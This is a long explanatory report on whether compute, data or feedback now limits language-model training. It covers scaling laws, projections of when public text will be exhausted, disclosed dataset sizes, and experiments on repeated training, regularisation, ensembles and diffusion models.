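# From computing power to data: what now limits AI training, and the search for new training signals

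## What it means for AI to be short of computing power, data or feedback

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training. The program processes an example, an automatic procedure measures the error in its output, and each parameter shifts slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training requires compute, meaning arithmetic operations and the chips that perform them. It also requires data, which developers count in tokens, units of text somewhat shorter on average than a word.

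Many researchers and developers now think chips are easier to add than data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that text on the web grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the compute used in the first stage of training quadruples annually. In *A Stargate for Data*, the AI researcher Will Depue writes that the field is entering a "data-limited regime" after years of abundant web text and too few chips, and that hard practice problems are also running short. The growth rates alone do not show that training is short of data, because a stock that grows slowly can still be far larger than anyone needs. Whether there is a shortage depends on how much text training uses, how much the results would improve with more text, and whether something else could replace text.

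### What a model learns from at each stage

A training signal is any information the training process uses to decide how to change the parameters. In pretraining, the first stage, the signal is the next token. The model reads part of a document and assigns a probability to every token that could follow, and training raises the probability of the one that did. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the goal as maximising the sum of log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), where x_t is the token at position t, over a huge collection of text. Nobody has to mark the model's work, because the document already contains the answer. This made the web very useful, because every token of text that people had written there for other purposes could serve as a training signal.

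Developers of frontier models now add a midtraining stage, in which the model continues training on longer and more specialised material. The two models in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) were midtrained on 280 billion and 500 billion tokens.

The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses prompts paired with good responses and trains the model to raise the probability of each response given its prompt. The calculation is similar to that in pretraining, but a person or another model has to produce the responses. Practitioners often use "labels" loosely for these responses and for the ratings and corrections that human workers supply.

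In reinforcement learning, a model learns from grades on its own attempts at a task rather than from answers to copy. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and its grade is called the reward. Training makes the choices in well-graded attempts more likely. The reward can come from a person, a second model that imitates people's preferences, or a verifier, which is a procedure such as a unit test or a proof checker that checks whether the output is correct. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a verifier.

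The amount of data differs greatly between training stages. *LoopVL* (2026), which describes a model for images and text, reports 16.81 billion tokens of data for fine-tuning and 6 million for reinforcement learning. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) measures one of its reinforcement learning stages in prompts rather than tokens, listing 29,800 prompts and 1,400 training steps. A developer who is short of data for reinforcement learning needs tasks of the right difficulty, each with a grade that the developer can trust, rather than more web text.

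### Bottlenecks and marginal returns

A bottleneck here means the input that would improve results most per dollar spent on more of it, with the other inputs held fixed. Economists call that improvement the marginal return.

Suppose a developer has ten million dollars to spend on a model that fails many of the tasks in a test. Spending it on chips would let the model pass three more tasks, while spending it on data would add two. Compute is then the bottleneck, though data is also scarce, since more of it would help. Once the developer has bought the chips, another ten million would add only one task if spent on chips but still two if spent on data. The bottleneck has moved to data, even though the supply of data has not changed and more chips would still help. If the experts who write the data then doubled their fees, ten million dollars would add one task whether spent on chips or data.

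Saying that the bottleneck has moved from compute to data means that data now limits AI training more than compute does. Compute may still be scarce, but people often take the claim to mean that it has become plentiful.

The rise of RLVR suggests that developers had no surplus of computing power. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that RLVR had become a major new stage of training. He said it offered so much capability per dollar that it "gobbled up the compute that was originally intended for pretraining". RLVR gave developers a higher marginal return on their chips, but with a surplus they could have expanded it without taking chips from pretraining.

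### How much text a given amount of compute calls for

For pretraining, researchers can put numbers on these returns. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7,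 a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

These constants are wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), from the research group Epoch AI, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published chart and found that the original fit matched them poorly. The fit implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the original paper's other two methods gave about 20. The original team confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding had increased the error. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, which give an optimum of about 20.

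A training run takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must train a larger model on less text. Making the model 1 per cent larger shrinks the first penalty, A/N^a, by about *a* per cent, and the matching cut in text raises the second, B/D^b, by about *b* per cent. The best split is where the two effects cancel, at a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b. Zhao (2026) solves this condition in *From Approximation to Emergence* and finds that the best amount of text grows in proportion to compute raised to the power a/(a + b). With the corrected exponents that power is about 0.49, so if compute quadruples every year, the best amount of text roughly doubles every year, while the text on the web grows by 3 per cent.

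Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text rather than 300 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. The researchers estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters 216.2 trillion.

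The corrected formula also shows what happens when the training text runs out. In the table below, compute starts at Chinchilla's level and grows. In the middle column, the developer enlarges the model and the text by the same factor. In the right-hand column, the text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, each read once, and all the extra compute goes into a larger model.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Loss when text grows too | Loss when text stays fixed |
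|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.974 | 1.974 |
| 4× | 1.940 | 1.943 |
| 16× | 1.913 | 1.923 |
| 64× | 1.892 | 1.912 |
| 1,024× | 1.863 | 1.900 |
| Unlimited | 1.817 | 1.892 |

Differences in the second decimal place matter because the same formula gives Gopher and Chinchilla losses only 0.026 apart. The first quadrupling of compute helps almost as much without new text as with it. By 64 times the compute, the developer with more text has reached a loss that the other cannot beat with any number of chips. The lower rows extrapolate far beyond the runs used for the fit, so the trend down each column is more reliable than the exact figures. A run is compute-bound when chips are the limit and usable text remains, and data-bound when usable text is the limit and chips remain, but the shift from one to the other is gradual.

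AI training today can be short of either computing power or data. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 210 billion tokens from a collection of 2.28 trillion, about 9 per cent of a single pass, so computing power was the limit. The slowrun benchmark, described in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), is limited by data because it allows only 100 million tokens of web text but essentially unlimited computing power.

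Developers often want a small model because it is cheaper to run, and they train it far past the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts recent production systems at hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter. Kim and colleagues give 2,000 as a ratio for current practice. At that ratio, a model of Chinchilla's size would need 140 trillion tokens, nearly half of the 300 trillion tokens of useful public human text that Depue estimates exist.

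Developers can also get more out of the text they have by repeating it or having a model rewrite it. The classical formula cannot represent this because it treats a repeated token as a fresh one, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) replace D with D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of repeated or rewritten tokens and η, between 0 and 1, is the value of each relative to a fresh token. They call a run compute-bound while further passes over old text lower the loss, data-bound once only fresh text does, and model-bound once neither helps and the model is too small.

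Their measurements on a model of 30 million parameters also showed that, along one path through the possible combinations of compute and fresh text, adding only one of the two left the loss roughly unchanged. Lowering it required more of both. The model is tiny by current standards, and the exact path will differ for larger ones, but where both inputs are needed in this way, neither is the single limit.

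### Quantity, quality and coverage

D is the number of tokens, regardless of their content. Zhao distinguishes raw tokens from effective information because two collections of the same length can differ in duplication, difficulty and relevance. The optimum may also depend on these differences. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which the optimal number of tokens per parameter was lower for better data.

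Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) offers a more useful division, which it credits to Herbie Bradley. Data quantity means more of what a developer already has, such as more Wikipedia-style articles. Data quality means better demonstrations of the same skills, such as expert-curated, step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Data coverage means knowledge or skills missing from the existing collection, such as how to operate the machines in a factory.

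Fixing one of these shortages can leave another in place. A model that rewrites encyclopaedia articles adds to the quantity of data, and perhaps to its quality, but adds no information about how a particular factory runs. According to Forethought, limits on quantity and quality already somewhat reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. On coverage, it says that coding data is abundant, while data that demonstrates good research taste is much rarer.

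### The alleged sequence

Many commentators combine these pieces into a history in which the limit was first compute, then text, then labels from skilled people, and is now, or soon will be, real-world signal. This signal is feedback from an actual outcome, such as that of an experiment, a customer or a machine. Different people support different steps. In *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Yao (2026) describes a contest that has moved from compute and parameters to data, precision and legal compliance. AfterQuery, which sells data made by experts and so profits if its customers accept its view, says the limit is now the supply of those experts rather than compute or pretraining text. The argument for the last step is that a model which improves itself against simulated tests will learn to pass the tests, and that only real-world use can show whether it has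 learned to do the work.

The idea that the main limit moved from computing power to data and then to feedback is a hypothesis. It requires that, at each step, the marginal return on the next input overtook the return on the previous one. The steps might instead overlap, with different skills limited by different inputs at the same time. They might also not be separate, because rollouts use computing power, and a developer with more chips can generate and grade more of them.

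No single kind of evidence is enough to show whether AI training is short of computing power, data or feedback. Projections of the text supply can estimate when developers would use up public writing, but not how much running out would hurt. Controlled experiments come closest to measuring marginal returns, since a researcher can hold one input fixed and vary another, but most use models far smaller than those on sale. Prices and spending show what developers will pay for a little more of each input, although a price may rise because of a supplier's costs or market power as well as the buyer's need. Reports from laboratories and workplaces can show where practice on simulated tasks fails to carry over to real ones, though companies choose which cases to publish. Forecasts do not measure today's training, but they do state the assumptions under which a shortage would persist.

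## Projections of how long the supply of human text will last

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI (2022) projected how much public human writing is fit for training and how much developers will want for their largest models. In a 2024 revision, they expected good text to run out about four years later than they had first projected. They now estimate a usable stock of about 300 trillion tokens, which is also Depue's figure, and expect developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

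### Estimating the stock

Nobody has counted the pages on the web, so the team estimated the size of Google's index. They took 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web documents and checked how many results Google reported for each. If a word occurs in 1 per cent of sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Estimates from the 100 words varied widely, with a median of 250 billion pages, and the team's 95 per cent interval runs from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Google's reported counts are also unreliable, since its ordinary search page showed about half as many results as the programming interface the team used.

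An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. Combined with the central estimate of the number of pages, these values give about 440 trillion tokens. The team instead drew each value many times from its range of uncertainty, which gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is spam, boilerplate or otherwise useless. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of it without much loss of performance, based on experiments in which other researchers filtered web text and trained models on what remained. They also allowed for repetition, because earlier experiments had suggested that training on the same text many times could be worth as much as having 3 to 15 times more of it. They capped the gain at 5 times because the upper figure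 would need an impractical number of passes.

With values inside those ranges, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion, and tripling that to allow for repeated training on the same text gives about 300 trillion. Roughly two thirds of the estimate therefore comes from repetition. In an article with the same title as the paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) give the estimate a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

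The supply grows slowly. The text on an average page has lengthened by 2 to 4 per cent a year, and Google's index showed no clear growth over a decade, perhaps because old pages vanish about as fast as new ones appear. The team put growth at 0 to 10 per cent a year. As a check, they also estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and about 3,100 trillion in total since the internet began, including text that search engines cannot reach. The number of users rises by only 2 to 4 per cent a year, and the team assumed that each writes a constant amount, so the stock grows by almost the same quantity every year. The compute used in training, by contrast, has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned.

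### Projecting the demand

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways. The first extrapolates from past growth in training datasets, which was 2.4-fold a year among about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. The largest dataset in their projection held around 10 trillion tokens. If that growth continued, the largest would exceed a quadrillion tokens by 2030.

The second starts from a forecast of the compute in the largest training run, C, and assumes the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Since training takes 6 × N × D operations and N is D/20, the required text is

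D = √(20C/6)

This projection rises more slowly after about 2030, because money, chips and electricity limit the size of training runs. The team gave the two projections equal weight. In the median case, demand meets supply in 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032. The largest run in 2028 would take about 5 × 10^28 operations, roughly a thousand times the team's estimate for GPT-4.

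The projection depends little on how fast the web grows. If the stock of text grew by 20 per cent a year, after a decade it would be about 2.4 times as large as if it had grown by 10 per cent. Demand grows by that factor in one year.

### Why the date moved

*Will we run out of ML data?*, Epoch's summary of the 2022 version, projects that high-quality text will run out "before 2026" and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The 2024 article gives the earlier prediction for high-quality text as 2024. In 2022 the team assumed that good training text was an even mixture of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which gave a stock of about 10 trillion tokens. Later research showed that carefully filtered web text could outperform the curated sources, which raised the estimate fivefold. The finding that models can usefully train on the same text more than once raised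 it by a further factor of two to five.

The stock became 10 to 25 times larger, but the date moved by only about four years. Demand that grows 2.4-fold a year absorbs a tenfold increase in supply in 2.6 years and a 25-fold increase in 3.7 years, so even a large error in the estimate of the web's size would shift the date by only a few years in either direction.

Epoch has since restated the projection in *AI in 2030*. It keeps the estimated stock at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens, estimates that datasets grow 2.7-fold a year and concludes that developers could use up public human text before 2030. The newest items on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, which run to November 2026, cover chips, data centres and spending and give no new estimate of the text stock.

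### The largest disclosed datasets

Since 2025, the amounts of training data that developers report have fallen below projected demand. Meta reported training its Llama 4 models on more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video, over twice the amount for Llama 3. A Meta document quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives about 40 trillion for one of these models, Llama 4 Scout. The table compares that figure with others from *Synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), a list of disclosed training data for open models, and from the technical reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026).

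| Model | Date | Training tokens | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | Text |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | about 40 trillion | Text, images, video |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | May 2025 | 36 trillion | 119 languages |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 30.5 trillion | About half mixed images and text |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | Pretraining data, not broken down |
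| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | Web pages, code, mathematics, long documents |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | June 2026 | 30 trillion, plus 3.55 trillion in midtraining | Human text and code, no synthetic text in pretraining |

If training datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year from the size of Llama 3.1's, they would have reached about 90 trillion tokens by the middle of 2026. The disclosed datasets are about a third of that size, and none from 2026 is larger than the largest from 2025. Developers may have found that good text was getting scarce, or they may have moved compute to reinforcement learning, which needs far less human text. The largest datasets may also be secret. The table includes only developers that publish dataset sizes, and OpenAI and Google did not report them for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

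### How many years remain

Suppose that the largest run today uses 40 trillion tokens, that compute grows fivefold a year and that the best amount of text grows as the square root of compute. Demand then grows by √5, or about 2.24, each year. The time until it reaches 300 trillion tokens is

ln(300/40) / ln(√5) ≈ 2.5 years

The stock of text would run out in the middle of 2029, counting from the end of 2026, or in late 2027, counting from the release of Llama 4 Scout. The time to exhaustion falls to 1.1 years if the stock is 100 trillion tokens and rises to 4 years if it is 1,000 trillion. In the final year before exhaustion, demand would grow by about 165 trillion tokens, while a web growing by 5 per cent a year would add 15 trillion.

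The supply of text will run out sooner if developers overtrain models, which means using more than the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter. For the same compute, multiplying the ratio of tokens to parameters by k requires √k times as much text.

| Tokens per parameter | Text for the same compute today | Years until 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (compute-optimal) | 40 trillion | 2.5 |
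| 100 | 89 trillion | 1.5 |
| 500 | 200 trillion | 0.5 |
| 2,000 | 400 trillion | Already passed |

A fivefold increase in the ratio brings full use of the supply forward by exactly one year, because it raises demand as much as a year of fivefold growth in compute. Epoch's own projections show a similar pattern, with full use in 2027 if developers exceed the optimal ratio fivefold and in 2025 if they exceed it a hundredfold. 2025 has passed, and no developer has disclosed a dataset close to 300 trillion tokens.

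One reason is that developers have reached very high ratios by using small models rather than enormous datasets. Llama 4 Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its parameters, 17 billion out of 109 billion. It was trained on 40 trillion tokens, or about 2,350 for each active parameter. The run took around 4 × 10^24 operations, less than a hundredth of what a compute-optimal model would need to use that much text. A developer that already trains at this ratio, and keeps it, still has the 2.5 years in the first row. Overtraining brings the date forward once, when the developer adopts it, but does not make demand grow faster afterwards.

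The optimal ratio itself may be higher than Epoch assumed. Microsoft AI treats 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter as close to optimal for its mixture-of-experts design, and trains its main models on 500 to 1,000. In the example above, replacing Epoch's ratio of 20 with 100 to 200 would bring the date forward by 1 to 1.4 years.

### The available-data ratio

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, express the shortage as a ratio. The paper introduces SynPro, a method for rewriting training text, and defines

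α = organic tokens available / compute-optimal tokens for the budget

Organic tokens are text that people wrote for purposes other than training AI. A run is compute-bound when α is above 1 and data-bound when it is below 1. Yu and Xiong say frontier pretraining is heading for an α of about 0.1. They reason that the next generation of models needs about 100 times more compute and therefore 10 times more text.

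That reasoning assumes that developers have no text to spare today, but Epoch's figures imply that they do. Yu and Xiong's ratio counts each document once, so it should be calculated from Epoch's estimate of 100 trillion or so tokens of distinct usable text, not the 300 trillion that includes rereading. For a compute-optimal run on 40 trillion tokens, α is then 2.5. It would fall to 0.1 when a compute-optimal run needed 1,000 trillion tokens, about four years later at the growth rate in the example. But a developer that has collected only 30 trillion tokens has an α of 0.75 for the same 40-trillion-token run. This helps explain why Yu and Xiong write that compute is no longer the main bottleneck, while Epoch AI says that compute still limits training more than text does.

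A ratio below 1 does not halt progress either. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that a developer with 300 trillion tokens could gain as much by enlarging only the model as by using up to 100 times more compute to scale both the model and the text. With the corrected scaling-law constants, the same calculation gives about 80 times.

### Text that developers cannot reach or use

Epoch estimates the stock of text on the indexed web, but no developer has all of it. Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open training collections, holds about 130 trillion tokens before filtering, roughly a quarter of the estimate for Google's index.

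Site owners are also withdrawing text. They can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, to stay away. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits training data, found that within about a year owners had put 5 per cent of the tokens in C4, a widely used web collection, fully off limits to AI crawlers. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the share was 28 per cent. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4. If demand grows as in the example above, losing 5 per cent of the stock brings exhaustion forward by about three weeks, and losing 45 per cent by nine months. The greater harm is to quality, because the best-maintained sites block crawlers more often.

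Copyright has a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* argues that it will not greatly reduce the quantity of text, even if courts side with the owners. Individual writers would struggle to prove that a developer used their work, and large publishers can sell licences, as The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media have done with OpenAI. Epoch expects books and reputable news to be the main losses. A developer that avoided all copyright risk would have much less text. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest open collection of text that is either free of copyright or permissively licensed. It contains about two trillion tokens, a fifteenth of the text on which Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1.

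Token counts are a poor measure of a source's value, as books show. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, and in June 2025 a US judge ruled that this was fair use. The judge did not excuse the pirated copies the company had also downloaded. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. At 100,000 tokens each, those books contain about 48 billion tokens, less than 0.2 per cent of a 30-trillion-token dataset.

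The supply is also uneven between languages. Around 45 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl are in English and only about 5 per cent in Chinese. If usable text is split the same way, there are about 5 trillion distinct tokens in Chinese. The true figure may be higher, since Villalobos and colleagues warn that Google and Common Crawl may miss much of the non-Western web, and a lot of Chinese writing is in closed apps such as WeChat. China's National Data Administration wants organisations to share more of their data, and its plan for 2024 to 2028 calls for more than 100 "trusted data spaces" where they can exchange it under agreed controls.

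So far the shortage of Chinese text has not kept Chinese developers from building large datasets. Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek have each disclosed datasets of between 28 trillion and 36 trillion tokens, about as large as Microsoft's, because their models also learn from other languages. The datasets lack coverage of knowledge written down mainly in Chinese.

### What a count of tokens leaves out

Epoch's projection treats all text that passes the filter as equal. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted measure of quality, and define better data as data that produces a better model at the same size. Machine-written text complicates the count further, since the web can grow while the human-written part does not. *DeepSeek-V4* describes filtering automatically generated pages out of its training data, and *MAI-Thinking-1* describes filtering out AI-written content.

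The main estimate excludes private text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Adding them would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half, and the team doubts that developers could use most of this text, because of privacy law and because rival companies own it. The owners have an advantage. Meta, for example, trained Llama 4 partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Paying people to write would add little. The team calculates that ten million people typing all day for a year would produce 70 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

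Images and video could add much more training data, but the amount depends on how many tokens each image or second of video counts as. Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second, that is around 400 trillion tokens, more than the entire usable stock of text. Some current models use 1,024 tokens per image, which would raise the token count for the same images more than 40 times without adding anything to learn from. It is also unclear how much training on images improves a model's use of language.

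The count is least informative about reinforcement learning. Epoch cites an estimate that DeepSeek trained R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, on tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, and that the model generated trillions of tokens attempting the problems.

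## Training experiments in which text is limited and computing power is not

A developer who runs out of new text can still spend more computing power on the text already collected. To measure how much that helps, researchers train on a small collection of unique text with far more compute than its size would normally justify, and see how low they can push the loss on held-out text. The collections usually contain between 25 million and a few billion tokens, because using thousands of times the usual compute is practical only at that size. Researchers use the extra compute to train on the text repeatedly, enlarge the model or train several models.

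### What a repeated pass is worth

Early large language models mostly read their training text once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what further passes, which researchers call epochs, would add. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once. They summarised their runs in a formula for effective data:

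D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect. R* sets how fast repetition loses its value. Its fitted value was about 15, so a token loses roughly a fifteenth of its remaining value each time the model rereads it. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text and 16 passes are worth 10.5 times, but more passes can never bring the total above 16 times. The estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens includes a tripling, which would take only slightly more than three passes.

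In this formula, an extra pass over the data can be useless but never harmful, whereas real runs can get worse. The loss of models trained for 44 passes began to rise partway through training, and Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that their formula badly underestimates the final loss of such runs.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated text directly. For each model size, they trained a series of models on fresh text and used the results to find how much fresh text would have matched each run on repeated text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Where they could compare a repeated run with a single pass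 over the same text, the repeated run did worse in about a quarter of cases.

They also explained why earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models suffer more from repetition. The loss added by repetition depended on one quantity:

z = (R × N)/U

R is again the number of extra passes, and N is the number of parameters. If the text stays fixed while the model grows, z rises. With a billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to about 4 for one of 2 billion. If the text grows in step with the model, z hardly changes, and on web pages the best number of passes stayed near four at every model size. A developer who has run out of text is in the first situation, so the best number of passes falls as the developer enlarges the model.

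The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. When the text grew with the model, 12 passes over web pages still gave a lower loss than one pass, while 12 passes over code gave a much higher one. Chai and Xiong suggest that code is more predictable and so loses its training value sooner. Reading each block of text several times in a row also did far more damage than returning to it once per pass.

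### Overfitting and regularisation

A model overfits when it improves on its training text by memorising details that do not help it predict other text. Similarly, a student who sees the same ten practice papers fifty times may memorise the answers without learning the method. As a model overfits, its loss on the training text keeps falling, while its loss on held-back text stops falling and then rises. Larger models and more passes over the same text both make memorising easier.

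Regularisation is any change to training that discourages this. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so a parameter stays large only if many examples keep pushing it away from zero. Dropout sets a random selection of the model's internal values to zero at each step, which stops the model from relying on any one of them. Developers who train on their text only once have little need for either, and many have kept a weight decay of 0.1 from earlier models.

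Kim and colleagues tested what happens when that setting meets a shortage of text. They allowed themselves 200 million tokens of web text. At 20 tokens per parameter that calls for a model of 10 million parameters, but they trained models of up to 1.4 billion. Under the standard recipe, making the model ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the team had tuned the number of passes for each. The largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. With that change, larger models were always better, and the loss followed

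L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. As N grows, the second term vanishes, so 3.43 is the estimated loss of an unlimited model trained this way. Kim and colleagues compare recipes by these limits, on the reasoning that a developer with unlimited compute should choose whichever recipe ends lowest, however slowly it gets there. Training with three different random seeds moved the estimated limits by at most 0.02.

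### Ensembles and distillation

Training an ensemble of models made better use of the compute than enlarging one model. In an ensemble, a developer trains several models on the same text, each with a different random start and reading order, and averages their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each beat the limit of 3.43 for a single model of any size. One explanation is that text contains many overlapping clues to the next word, and each model learns a different subset of them. The models worked better together when each overfitted a little, with twice as many passes over the text and half the weight decay that suited a single model.

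The table gives the limits for 200 million tokens. The data multiplier is how many times as much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. The last column gives the multiplier for models the team actually trained.

| Recipe | Lowest loss | Data multiplier at the limit | Data multiplier measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, one model | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 (1.4 billion parameters) |
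| Strong weight decay, ensemble | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 (five such models) |

The measured figures are more reliable than the limit for ensembles, which comes from fitting one curve to the end points of others. Substituting computing power for text also takes far more computation. If each of the five models made 16 passes, as the team's rule for ensembles implies, training them took about 1.3 × 10^20 operations, about 11,000 times the 1.2 × 10^16 needed for a compute-optimal run on 200 million tokens.

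Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation as running one. Kim and colleagues reduced this by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's output. Their teacher, an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, generated text without a prompt, and they trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The best single model of that size had reached a loss of 3.57, and the ensemble 3.32. The student reached 3.36, keeping 83 per cent of the ensemble's gain while needing an eighth of the computation to run. A student also improved on a single teacher of its own size, even though the teacher had learned only from the same text. The researchers suggest that the student in effect combines the teacher with a second model, because it starts from different random parameters.

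The lower losses came with better scores on three simple tests of science and everyday reasoning, on which the best ensemble beat the best model without strong regularisation by 9 per cent on average. The team also continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on mathematics tests, against 39.2 per cent for one model trained on the full 73 billion. The paper calls this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but some of the gain comes from better settings. The full run used the settings of an earlier project, and using smaller batches raised the score after training on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent. Extra weight decay did not help in this experiment.

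### Diffusion models and the order of prediction

Another way to get more from repeated text is to change the training task. A standard language model is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each token from those before it. Training a masked diffusion language model involves hiding a random share of the tokens in each passage, from almost none to all of them, and having the model predict the hidden ones from whatever tokens remain visible on either side. To write text, the model starts with every position hidden and fills them in over several steps.

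Given the sentence "the cat chased the mouse", an autoregressive model predicts "mouse" from the four words before it on every pass. A diffusion model might predict "mouse" on one pass, "cat" from "chased the mouse" on another, and both "chased" and "mouse" from "the cat" on a third. A passage of L tokens has L left-to-right predictions, but there are 2^L ways to choose which tokens to hide. Many of these choices produce almost the same training signal, but the model rarely gets exactly the same prediction task twice, so it is harder for it to memorise the answers.

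Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on between 25 million and 100 million unique tokens. With 100 million, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 and was still improving. They estimated that repeated text was nearly as good as fresh text for about 100 passes in diffusion training and about four in autoregressive training. To test whether the order of prediction was responsible for the difference, they trained autoregressive models on the same text in its normal order and several shuffled ones. With 16 orders, the loss came close to that of diffusion.

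Diffusion models also had an advantage with more text. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two models of 1.7 billion parameters for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens, mostly Python code, and the diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one on coding tests. In smaller runs, a diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens roughly matched an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion. But Ni and colleagues estimate that diffusion models need more than 100 times as much training compute as autoregressive models to reach their best performance. Diffusion models also overfit eventually, and autoregressive models performed better when unique text was plentiful.

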